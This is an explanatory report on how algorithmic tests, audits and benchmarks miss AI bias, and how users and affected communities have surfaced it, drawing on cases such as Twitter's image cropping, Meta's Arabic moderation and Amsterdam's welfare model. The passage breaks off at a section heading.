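# How users and affected communities find AI bias that testing misses, and how to build their reports into development

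## How AI systems are tested for bias, and what the tests leave out

An AI system is biased when it systematically treats or portrays groups of people differently in a way that is unfair or harmful to some of them. For example, a hiring tool is biased if it rejects applicants of one race more often than equally good applicants of another. An image captioner is biased if it labels photographs of female doctors "nurse". Developers, regulators and academic researchers look for bias mostly through algorithmic testing. They prepare a set of inputs, decide which groups to compare and what the right outputs would be, and measure how the system does.

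People outside the testing process also find biases. Some use the system, while others are affected by it without using it, such as job applicants scored by an employer's software. An affected community is a group of people who share a characteristic or situation and are affected by a system, whether or not they use it. How much users and affected communities can add depends on what the tests already cover, which is a lot.

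### Measures, benchmarks and audits

The most basic test compares error rates across groups of people. A tester takes cases with known answers, sorts them by group, and counts how often the system is wrong for each group. A measured difference between groups in an outcome or error rate is called a disparity. A disparity may not be unfair, since it can come from chance or from a difference that matters for the task.

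In hiring, nobody knows the right answer at the time of the decision, so testers compare selection rates instead. US guidance on employment discrimination uses a simple fraction:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a system selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant (a z-statistic of at least 1.96, the usual 5% threshold).

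Rates like these measure bias in decisions better than bias in writing or pictures. When a chatbot writes a story, the harm often comes from what the story suggests about a group. Researchers call this a representational harm, as opposed to an allocative harm such as a lost job or loan. Developers often look for representational harms with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. One of the best known, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions in which a wrong answer matches a stereotype.

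An audit is an organised investigation of whether a system behaves harmfully, and it is broader than a single test. Either the developer or an outsider can run one. Internal auditors can work before release and with full access. Outsiders usually have to infer how a system works from its outputs, and Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) describe five ways of doing so in *Auditing Algorithms*. They took the idea from field experiments in which researchers sent employers matching résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha.

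- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it, though harmful behaviour may emerge only when the code meets particular data.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users about their ordinary dealings with a platform, and so depend on users' memories and on having recruited the right mix of people.
- In a scraping audit, they send a platform repeated automated queries and record the results, which may break its terms of service.
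- In a sock puppet audit, they write programs that pose as users who differ in some chosen trait.
- In a crowdsourced audit, they hire or recruit real people to do the same job, the design that Sandvig and colleagues thought most promising.

In all five, the researcher chooses the question. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) points out that even in a crowdsourced audit, the hired testers carry out small tasks that someone else designed.

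### How an average hides a subgroup

Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of cases in group A and on 10% in group B. A test that compares the two groups finds no disparity. Now suppose that a tenth of the people in B belong to a subgroup, that is, they share some further characteristic, such as being over 60. With 1,000 people in each group, the errors could fall like this:

| | People | Error rate | Errors |
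|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Subgroup within B | 100 | 46% | 46 |
| Rest of B | 900 | 6% | 54 |

The system makes errors on people in the subgroup more than seven times as often as on the rest of group B. It still passes the group test, and would at any threshold, because groups A and B have the same average error rate. The error rate for the rest of B is lower than for group A, which offsets the subgroup's higher rate in B's average.

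Splitting B by the right characteristics exposes the problem, but it is hard to know which characteristics those are. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 59,048 possible subgroups if each characteristic can also be left unspecified, and finer splits leave fewer test cases in each subgroup. Cha (2026) notes in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that exhaustive testing of this kind can be intractable.

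Much the same has happened in real hiring, with positions in place of subgroups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model used their play to classify them as "recommend" or "do not recommend". Pooled over all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The resulting impact ratio of 0.90 comfortably passes and is in line with what the vendor's own researchers had published.

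US guidelines, however, judge each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, 10.62% of the positions they could test showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and 5.32% showed it on Asian applicants. Of all the applications that Black people submitted, 25.87% went to positions that showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Some press coverage, including *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), reported this as 26% of Black applicants, but 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Bommasani's co-author Sarah Bana explains in Dunham's article that a model can look balanced on average if it favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs.

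Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model it built. The researchers do not yet know why bias remained, according to Stanford University (2026), where several of them work. Their results are strong evidence that a pooled audit can mislead. This matters for New York City, which requires bias audits of hiring tools and whose worked example appears to merge data across positions and employers. The results are weaker evidence about hiring software in general, because they cover one vendor, games rather than résumés, and a period that ended in 2022. Adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation, but it does not settle whether an employer broke the law.

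No applicant had to complain for this bias to come to light. A finer test revealed it once someone had the data and chose to split it by position.

### Where testers do not look

Testers often don't compare results for the right groups because nobody has thought to include them. The fullest early evidence predates the current generation of AI. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed a wider group of 267 practitioners. A technical director told them that people start with attributes like ethnicity and gender, but that for software that grades writing, the important difference may be between native and non-native speakers.

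Listing a group in a bias test does not help much without data on who belongs to it. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) names six fairness toolkits, including Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and all six require demographic data that practitioners often struggle to get. Companies that serve American schools, for instance, are typically not allowed to collect pupils' race or gender. Even in the pymetrics records, about 60% of applicants had no race on file.

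In the survey, 51% of respondents called it "very" or "extremely" accurate that their teams, despite running user studies, often discovered serious issues only after deployment. Among those whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that there might be some. The interviewers had sought out teams whose products had attracted press coverage for bias, so the interviews probably overrepresent people who already cared about it. The answers date from 2018, and developers have built many more tests since, so the figures are best read as an early record of the problem.

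A team can also list the right groups and still miss a harm. One image-captioning team spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in its product. It learned only after release that the system labelled mosques, synagogues and other religious sites as "churches". Shen and colleagues attribute this account to Holstein's research, although the 2018 paper does not include it. The team had been checking how the system described people. A photograph of a mosque may have nobody in it, so a test that sorts pictures by the race and gender of the person shown can miss it.

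The hiring data contain another harm of this sort. Of applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% got a "do not recommend" from all ten, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An audit of one employer cannot detect this harm because it lies in the pattern of decisions across employers.

Other biases appear only in settings that testers did not reproduce. A practitioner in educational software told Holstein and colleagues that a company may know a school's demographics but not know that only the gifted or the remedial pupils use its product. Twitter had tested its image-cropping algorithm for bias before users found that it favoured white faces over Black ones. In 2023, leading developers of generative AI, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the US government that they would audit their own models before release. *Teaching Parrots to See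 Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten corporate self-audits and found that real uses in education, creative work and public policy were notably absent. The audits concentrated on hostile users in hypothetical scenarios and relied on AI models to approximate effects on people.

That emphasis makes sense for some dangers. Someone who wants help with a weapon has to work to get it, so a tester should imitate a determined attacker. But bias can appear without anyone trying to provoke it. A teacher who asks for a story about a pupil can receive a demeaning one. The review appeared in August 2025, and individual companies may have changed their practices since.

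A test that was adequate when it was run can become outdated as the system or people's standards change. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with people on Twitter, began to produce misogynistic and racist messages within 24 hours of its release, after users approached it in ways its developers had not foreseen. Microsoft shut it down. Any test before launch would have examined a different system from the one running a day later. People's standards also change, though more slowly. Cha gives the hypothetical case of a user who at first likes getting food recommendations from their own culture but, after learning more about microaggressions, finds the same recommendations reductive.

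Finally, a system may be biased in how it treats the person asking rather than in what it says about others. Cha cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a GPT model was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to users with names associated with women. Neither recommendation contains a stereotype, so a tester who read the answers without knowing the names would have no reason to suspect bias.

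Cha generalises from cases like this one, arguing that most audits assume that testers can specify a harm apart from real interaction, that members of a group experience it alike, and that it stays the same over time. All three assumptions weaken once a system adapts to each user's history, so Cha wants audits to examine the interactions themselves and give users ways to say what is harming them as it occurs. Cha objects to relying on a personalised system to learn what each user minds, because the users with the most to correct would do the most unpaid work and give up the most privacy, and they would disproportionately be people in minority groups.

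Cha's paper is a position paper and contains no measurements of its own. The film example came from an ordinary test in which researchers varied the names and compared the answers, so testing can find this kind of bias once somebody has thought of it. Harms that build up over months of conversation are harder to test for, since a tester would have to simulate those months.

### Searching for stereotypes without a list

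Automated methods can also look for biases that testers don't already suspect. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) looked for stereotypes without listing them in advance. Part of the motive was that models were already scoring very high on existing benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, which leaves almost nothing to measure. Passing such a benchmark shows that a model can recognise a stereotype in a question, but not what it writes in open-ended text.

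So they had 23 models write short stories. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Everything else was open. With 79 possible trait values, that makes 2,844 stories per model in each language, and about 650,000 over ten languages. An ensemble of three language models then extracted the character's other traits from each story, and the researchers looked for traits that went together too often. Their measure was the lift:

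lift(a, b) = P(character has b, given that the prompt set a) ÷ P(character has b)

If 10% of all characters worked in the arts but 30% of non-binary characters did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept pairs that had a lift of at least 2 and passed a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons. They found 1,580 distinct associations, many of them harmless, such as the link between old age and retirement.

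Every model also produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All 23 models disproportionately placed non-binary characters in the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish characters with financial professions. More capable models did no better than weaker ones. Roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so a test in English alone would have missed many of them.

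This is a real success for automation, and individual users would have trouble matching it. There is nothing wrong with one story about a Jewish banker, and no reader sees the thousands of stories it takes to notice that the proportions are biased.

Le Jeune and colleagues did not list the stereotypes in advance, but they did list the 19 kinds of trait and the 79 values, so a trait outside that list could not appear in the results. To decide which associations were harmful, they recruited 247 people in the UK, about eight for each pair of traits, and counted an association as harmful when the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Nearly 90% of the raters were white. The researchers wanted a uniform panel because opposing cultural assumptions would have made the ratings harder to interpret, but they acknowledge that British raters may not recognise a stereotype that hurts people in another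 country. They therefore treat their counts of harmful associations as lower bounds, especially outside English.

The researchers also had the same 23 models rate how harmful the stereotypes were. The models' ratings broadly followed the human ones (a rank correlation of 0.62), but they understated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, among others. Education and income are also among the traits where the models produced harmful associations most often, so a developer who relied on models to judge harm would underestimate it in some of the areas where it occurs most.

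### What affected people know

The argument for involving affected people starts from the remaining decisions about which groups and traits to list, where to look, and what counts as harm. Shen and colleagues argue that auditors may lack the cultural background and lived experience to recognise a harmful behaviour, or even to know where to search for it. For example, someone who worships at a mosque can tell without a test set that "church" is the wrong caption.

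A developer of another image-captioning system told Holstein and colleagues about customers' complaints that it recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. The team could not easily fix this by adding photographs, because nobody on it knew what the missing celebrities looked like. The developer could have checked pictures of Beyoncé, but not of a star from Taiwan. The researchers recommend more varied teams, which would help here, but they doubt that this is enough for a product used worldwide, because no single team is likely to have all the cultural knowledge required. Tools that let people without technical training run their own audits are based on the same reasoning.

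Many systems respond differently to different people, so one person's trial and error is unlikely to reveal how a system behaves across all its users, as Sandvig and colleagues pointed out in 2014. Someone who receives a film recommendation does not see what it would have been under another name. Bias is even harder for job applicants to detect. The pymetrics models declined to recommend 41.8% of applications on average, so rejection was common in every group, and a Black applicant whom a model turned down could not tell whether race played any part. Even with all the records, Bommasani and colleagues tested a position for adverse impact only if at least 30 of its applicants had stated their race.

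## Cases in which affected people found bias that testing had missed

The best-known case of users finding bias concerns cropped photographs on Twitter, probably in part because users could check the results themselves. Unlike a rejected job applicant, someone who posted a photograph could compare the original with the cropped preview and easily try again. In other cases, people had much less evidence. Palestinians whose posts Facebook removed could not see how it handled everyone else's, and welfare recipients in Amsterdam had to judge a model before it had scored anyone.

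### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter cropped photographs automatically so that previews in the timeline would have a consistent size. Its early software looked for faces. In 2018 the company switched to software that used a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people look in a picture. The model gave each point on a grid a "saliency" score, an estimate of how likely a viewer was to look there, and the software cropped around the point with the highest score. If a picture showed two people too far apart to fit in the preview, the scores determined which of them appeared.

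Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how the company tested its image cropping for racial and gender bias before launch. Staff put two faces into one image in random order and recorded which face contained the top-scoring point. They ran 200 trials for each of four comparisons (white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, male and female) and found no bias. They did not publish the test.

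In September 2020 a researcher named Madland posted a screenshot on Twitter to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased him from a video call. Twitter's preview of the screenshot showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. When he swapped the two halves of the picture, the preview still showed only him.

Shen and colleagues reconstructed what happened next from the public threads. Other users made test pictures. One put Senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a long strip and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. To check whether the tie colors explained the result, the user swapped McConnell's red tie with Obama's blue one, and McConnell appeared again. People varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. A team lead from Twitter joined in to say that the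 algorithm did not use facial recognition.

One user pointed out at the time that striking examples like these could not show how often the model preferred white faces. Another user ran 92 trials with standardised portraits on a plain white background, and the model favoured Black faces. According to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020), Twitter first replied that its own testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias but that it had more analysis to do. On 1 October it admitted that it should have published its test, and it promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

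Three of the company's researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then measured the problem in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They sorted photographs of celebrities into four groups by race and gender. For each of the six possible pairs of groups, they drew 10,000 random pairs of photographs, joined each pair side by side and recorded which person the model chose. A model with no preference would choose each group 50% of the time, and 10,000 draws give a margin of error of about one percentage point. The table combines the largest gap they found with the four that Twitter reported in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

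| Comparison | Group the model favoured | How often it chose that group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

Twitter's first test probably missed the bias because it had too few trials and compared race and gender separately. Shen and colleagues think the test missed it because users handled the algorithm in ways the team had not anticipated, but the first test had much the same design as the later one. Its 200 trials left a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the model really chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would detect the preference only about one time in five. A comparison of white women with Black men would very probably have revealed the gap between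 them, even with 200 trials. These estimates assume that the faces in the first test were broadly like those in the second. A larger test with finer groups could have found the bias before launch, but nobody ran one until users complained.

Yee and colleagues could not fully explain the preference. When they scored each photograph alone and then compared the scores, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, while the preference for women remained. Contrast may be part of the explanation, because many of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. Always choosing the highest score increased the disparity, since a face that scores slightly higher is chosen every time and every viewer sees the same crop.

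Users had also complained that the software cropped to women's bodies instead of their heads. Twitter's researchers found little evidence of this when they tested 100 tall photographs of each gender. In each set, the crop missed the head at most three times, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. But Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, noticed that the pictures in the complaints were full-length shots from red-carpet events, with company logos behind the subject. They collected 336 such photographs of women, and Twitter's software cropped to the body in 138 of them, or 41%. In these cases, the point the software scored highest tended to be a logo or an accessory.

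So the complaint was right about the pictures that had prompted it, and Twitter's sample contained too few such pictures to show the problem. The second study does not establish that the software treated women worse than men, because the study included no men.

Prabhu and colleagues also recreated the format of the McConnell and Obama picture with standardised portraits. Twitter's software chose a white woman over a Black woman in 409 of 500 trials, a far larger gap than Yee and colleagues had measured. But small changes to the proportions, lighting or background could greatly change the results, so there is no single figure for how biased the algorithm was. The researchers warned that someone could pick conditions to support almost any conclusion.

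Yee and colleagues argued that adjusting the model until the percentages were equal would not be enough. Cropping out the darker-skinned of two people means something different under a caption about software engineers than under one about criminals, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Viewers who see a woman's body without her head do not know that a logo caused the crop. The researchers recommended giving the choice of crop back to users. After a trial that began in March 2021, Twitter started in May to show photographs of standard proportions in full and to give users an accurate preview before they posted. It also published its code and later held a contest to find further biases in the algorithm.

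### Arabic and Hebrew posts on Meta's platforms

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. People posted about the events on Facebook and Instagram, whose owner, Meta, removes posts that break its rules on matters such as hate speech, incitement and praise of terrorist organisations. Meta finds many of these posts with classifiers, which are models that sort posts into types, and human reviewers judge others.

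Twitter's test was too weak to detect the bias. Meta couldn't properly compare its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts because it had no measure of how many rule-breaking posts it failed to remove, and no data on how common such posts were in Israel or the Palestinian territories.

On 11 May people reported that posts with the hashtag #AlAqsa had disappeared from search results. Al-Aqsa is a mosque in Jerusalem and one of the holiest sites in Islam. A contractor's employee had added the hashtag to a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Between 14 and 20 May civil society organisations wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. Palestinian journalists reported losing access to their WhatsApp accounts.

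Digital and human rights groups had already been asking Meta for an independent review for years, according to a joint statement on Human Rights Watch's website (2022). Meta was planning a review when the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed decisions about posts on Meta's platforms, recommended one in September 2021. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to carry it out, and BSR's report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022), appeared a year later.

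BSR interviewed staff and affected people, examined individual cases and looked at Meta's internal data. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also flagged Arabic posts without a user report at a much higher rate than Hebrew posts. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Without a Hebrew classifier, Meta also left up more Hebrew posts that broke its rules. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and reviewers in the weeks before the crisis. But some Israelis also lost posts that broke no rule, and some incitement against Israelis stayed up.

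BSR suspected two causes for the wrongful removals in Arabic. The classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, which is less common than others, and they had learned from the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood it. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who spoke another dialect. The rules were another source of unequal treatment. Meta bases its list of dangerous organisations, which includes Hamas, partly on US law. Since Hamas governs Gaza, Palestinians could break the rule against praising it by commenting on their own government, and the penalties were steep.

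The review supports the complaint, but less firmly than a measurement like Twitter's would. It contains no error rates, because BSR judged that the data were not good enough to publish. It also makes its comparison per user rather than per post. If people in Gaza wrote more often about organisations on the list, Meta would check more of their posts and make more mistakes about them, even if it was equally accurate in both languages. BSR acknowledged that it had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. The burden on people who lost posts was the same whether the cause was lower accuracy or more checking, but the two causes would need different remedies.

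In their statement, the rights groups accused Meta of deliberately censoring Palestinians. BSR, however, found no sign that anyone at Meta had set out to harm a particular group, and called the bias unintentional.

Meta (2022) reports that it has built a Hebrew classifier since May 2021. The classifier should help Meta catch hostile posts in Hebrew, but it doesn't help Palestinians whose posts Meta removes by mistake. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, Meta made the change that affects them most directly. It launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends the post to reviewers likely to understand it.

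In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. That total is generous, because four of the 16 describe things that Meta says it was already doing before the review, and its definition of a completed recommendation includes partial implementation. Meta expects the dialect system to reduce errors but gives no figures showing that it has. Organisations that monitor antisemitism had sent BSR evidence of posts that Meta failed to remove in May 2021, but Meta could not say whether such posts had increased, because it did not count them. It has since dropped the idea of tracking how much hate speech targets each group, citing a lack of resources.

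### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam did far more testing than most developers. Its welfare department began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, the year the public learned that the Dutch tax and benefits system had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of those parents were migrants or migrants' children. The city wanted a fair alternative. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw followed the project. Their account was also published as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

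When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The model Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. Trained on 3,400 past investigations, it used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, to estimate the risk of a serious error in the application. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged people from different groups at similar rates.

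In the autumn of 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's comments, the city removed some variables, including age. But after three meetings the council still opposed the whole idea, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to run an algorithm on everyone.

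The city replied that caseworkers already checked every application, and that more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, so a better first screening could spare people an investigation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too afraid of another scandal.

The city ran its first bias test in May 2022, two months after the council's letter. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also tested the caseworkers, which developers rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. The team then changed how much weight different past cases had in training, and the model then wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal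 rates. The reporters confirmed this with their own analysis.

The city then tried the model on real applicants. It was biased again and did no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the bias this time was partly against women, whereas the first version had been harder on men. The project ended in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on applicants, so the reporters sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned the totals.

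The city's own measurements revealed the bias, first in the test on past cases and later in the pilot. The council asked for changes that might reduce bias, but its main objection was that the city should not score applicants at all, which would have applied to an unbiased model too. The record therefore does not show that welfare recipients foresaw the bias and the experts did not. Nor did the pilot settle whether the council was right about citizens' rights, though it did undercut the city's best answer, that the model would make screening fairer and more accurate.

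The council asked whether the benefit could justify the intrusion, a question that no bias test covered. The city could have addressed it in 2022, before it piloted the model on real applicants.

### The UK passport photo checker

Developers sometimes already know about the bias that users report. The British Home Office runs an online service that checks whether a photograph is suitable for a passport. Black applicants complained publicly that it misread their faces. One man got a message that his mouth looked open when his lips were closed. In October 2019 *New Scientist* reported on documents that the Home Office had released after a freedom of information request. They showed that the department's research before launch had found that people with very dark or very light skin had trouble getting a photograph accepted. Officials judged the overall performance good enough and launched the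 service anyway.

In 2020, BBC News ran more than 1,000 photographs of politicians through the UK passport photo checker. The checker rejected 22% of the pictures of dark-skinned women as poor quality, compared with 9% of those of light-skinned men. The complaints and the BBC's results were new to the public, but the Home Office already knew about the problem. More testing before launch would not have helped, and a better way for users to report bias would have helped only if it had also given someone a reason to act.

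### From a first complaint to a fix

Shen and colleagues compared several such episodes and divided them into four phases. In the first, initiation, somebody comes across a strange result, usually by accident and often when bias is already on their mind, as it was on Madland's when he posted about Zoom. In the second, raising awareness, that person tells others. In the third, hypothesising and testing, people propose explanations and test them, as they did with the politicians' ties. The last phase is remediation. At best the company changes the system, but the term also covers press coverage, lawsuits and users' own workarounds. For example, when TikTok users came to believe that the app's algorithm was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, some deliberately watched and commented on those videos to raise their ranking.

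The phases can overlap, and many episodes end early, as the complaint about women's bodies on Twitter did. It began in January 2019, twenty months before the one about race, after the news site VentureBeat posted a picture of two men and two women and the preview cut off both women's heads. Few people joined in, hardly anyone ran tests, and Twitter changed nothing. The people who started the two complaints had similarly large followings. Shen and colleagues suggest that the race complaint spread because anyone could make a new test picture and because the Black Lives Matter protests had drawn attention to racism in 2020, but they leave the question open.

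Whether users can talk to one another also seems to matter. On the travel site Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. They had no forum, so they warned each other in their hotel reviews. The flaw was real, and the site later lowered its minimum score to 1, but the case got little publicity. Business owners on the review site Yelp had a forum, where they developed the theory that Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. Their campaign drew wide attention and almost 700 complaints, but no one proved the theory. (Shen and colleagues call these lawsuits, but the article they cite describes complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission.) Judging by these two cases, publicity is a poor guide to whether a complaint is correct.

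The third phase depends most on the system. Twitter users could run as many trials as they liked. Palestinians on Facebook could collect examples of removed posts, but a comparison with Hebrew posts required Meta's internal data, so they had to wait for a reviewer with access to it. Bias may also reappear after a fix. Google announced in 2020 that it had dealt with a bias in its translation software, which assigned stereotypical genders to professions when translating from languages with gender-neutral pronouns. In 2021 users found the same problem in other languages.

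### How often users succeed

Shen and colleagues drew the four phases from a set of 15 cases. They began with prominent cases they already knew, then searched news sites and social media for words such as "bias", "users" and "community", so an episode could enter the set only if it had left a public trace. If people noticed a bias, told a few friends and gave up, their experience would not appear. The set therefore cannot be used to estimate how often users who notice a bias get it fixed, or what share of a system's biases users notice at all. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the set is not comprehensive and that their account of the phases is untested.

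The way the cases were selected also affects who appears in them. In nine of the 15, the people who started the episode worked with technology, as researchers, programmers or in other roles. One was Latanya Sweeney, a professor who searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement that linked it to an arrest record. Such people may be better at spotting bias, or they may just be better at getting journalists to listen. Not every case involved a bias that someone could demonstrate. Besides Yelp, the set includes the Apple Card, where a later investigation did not confirm users' suspicion of sex discrimination.

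A better way to learn what ordinary users notice is to recruit some and ask them. For *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues chose 23 people with a mix of backgrounds from 65 volunteers. For 14 days, the participants kept a diary of possibly harmful behaviour in any algorithmic system they used. They submitted 160 reports with supporting evidence. The reports covered race and gender, but also disability, body type, religion and social class, which bias tests cover less often.

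These people knew what to look for and earned $5 per report, up to a limit of $30, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would have reported anything unprompted. Payment was not the only motive, since the limit covered six reports per person and the group as a whole submitted more than that. The volunteers were also unrepresentative of the public. Twice as many women as men took part, even though the researchers invited every man who applied, and no applicant described themselves as very conservative. The 160 reports describe potential bias, and the count does not show how many would have been confirmed by a test like the one Yee and colleagues ran.

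## Deciding whom to ask

The choice of participants limits which biases an investigation can find. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) considers three answers to that question: the people who use a system, the people whom researchers recruit for a study or poll, and anyone who wants to report. The essay came out of a UC Berkeley workshop on public feedback for AI, where Emma Pierson showed poll results in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer who asks only users therefore hears mostly from people who like the product. Asking only users also leaves out people whom a system judges but who don't use it, such as Amsterdam's welfare applicants.

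| Whom to ask | What they can see | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Current users | Failures in ordinary use, in settings that testers did not reproduce | How the system treats other people, and why some people stopped using it |
| People whom a system judges but who never use it | What a decision did to them, and whether it rested on correct facts | The scores, and how other people fared |
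| Members of a particular community | Wrong or demeaning portrayals of their group | Harms to other groups, and to members unlike themselves |
| Paid crowdworkers, who do small online tasks | How many different people react to prepared cases | Anything absent from the cases, and stereotypes they believe |
| Domain experts | Errors that take training to recognise, such as an outdated medical formula | Harms outside their field, and how an answer strikes a layperson |
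| Open volunteers | Problems that nobody thought to ask about | Problems of people who never hear of the reporting channel or have no time for it |

These groups overlap, and the people recruited may need to be asked to draw on their own experience. For *WeAudit* (2025), Deng, Wang and colleagues asked 11 people aged 18 to 80 to look for bias in an image generator. The participants found more to say about places where they had lived, or jobs and hobbies they knew. With one exception, they drew on their own lives only after the researchers told them to. Five of the seven industry practitioners in the same study said they involve users largely to cover their teams' blind spots, and that their teams struggle to do it.

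### Physicians, equity experts and consumers

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases in Large Language Models* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of raters on the same material, in a study Google ran on its own medical language model, Med-PaLM 2. The 282 raters were 11 physicians, nine experts in health equity (the absence of unfair differences in health between groups) and 262 consumers from US survey panels, who had no professional training in either field. Together they gave 17,099 ratings.

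Raters read a question and the model's answer, then marked the answer as having no bias, minor bias or significant bias. Under the instructions, bias included stereotypes, information that is wrong for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced question. All three groups of raters rated answers to the same 238 questions, some ordinary medical questions and others written to provoke bias.

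| Raters | Share of individual ratings that reported bias | Answers that the majority rated as biased |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 4 of 238 (2%) |
| Health-equity experts | 22% | 19 of 238 (8%) |
| Consumers | 43% | 50 of 238 (21%) |

Some consumers may have seen bias that the professionals missed, but consumers hardly agreed with each other on which answers were biased. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, consumers scored 0.02, physicians 0.09 and equity experts 0.12. Alpha can be misleadingly low when almost nobody reports bias, but that doesn't explain the consumers' score, because they reported bias in 43% of their ratings. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers brought a broader range of perspectives and may also have reported bias out of caution when they could not judge the medical content. The study had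 no answer key that could distinguish between these explanations.

The gap between the two professional groups also depended on the questions. Across seven sets of questions designed to bring out bias, physicians reported bias in 14.1% of answers and equity experts in 12.6%.

Experts also missed bias in their own field. One answer repeated the false belief that Black and White patients have skin of different thickness. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts reported it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended a kidney-function formula that adjusts for race, although newer recommended formulas do not. Consumers did not rate these answers, so nobody knows whether they would have done better. I doubt they would have with the kidney formula, because recognising the problem takes specialist knowledge.

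In the consumer ratings, reports of bias also varied widely with the rater's age and race. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for people aged 65 and over. Black participants reported it in 59% and White participants in 37%, a difference that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. Women and men did not differ significantly.

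Each consumer rated only three answers, and the figure for Black participants comes from 33 people, so it is imprecise. The effect of age is so large that if a developer asks a young panel about one version of a model and an older panel about the next, the second version could look far less biased even if the model hasn't changed.

### What crowdworkers put first

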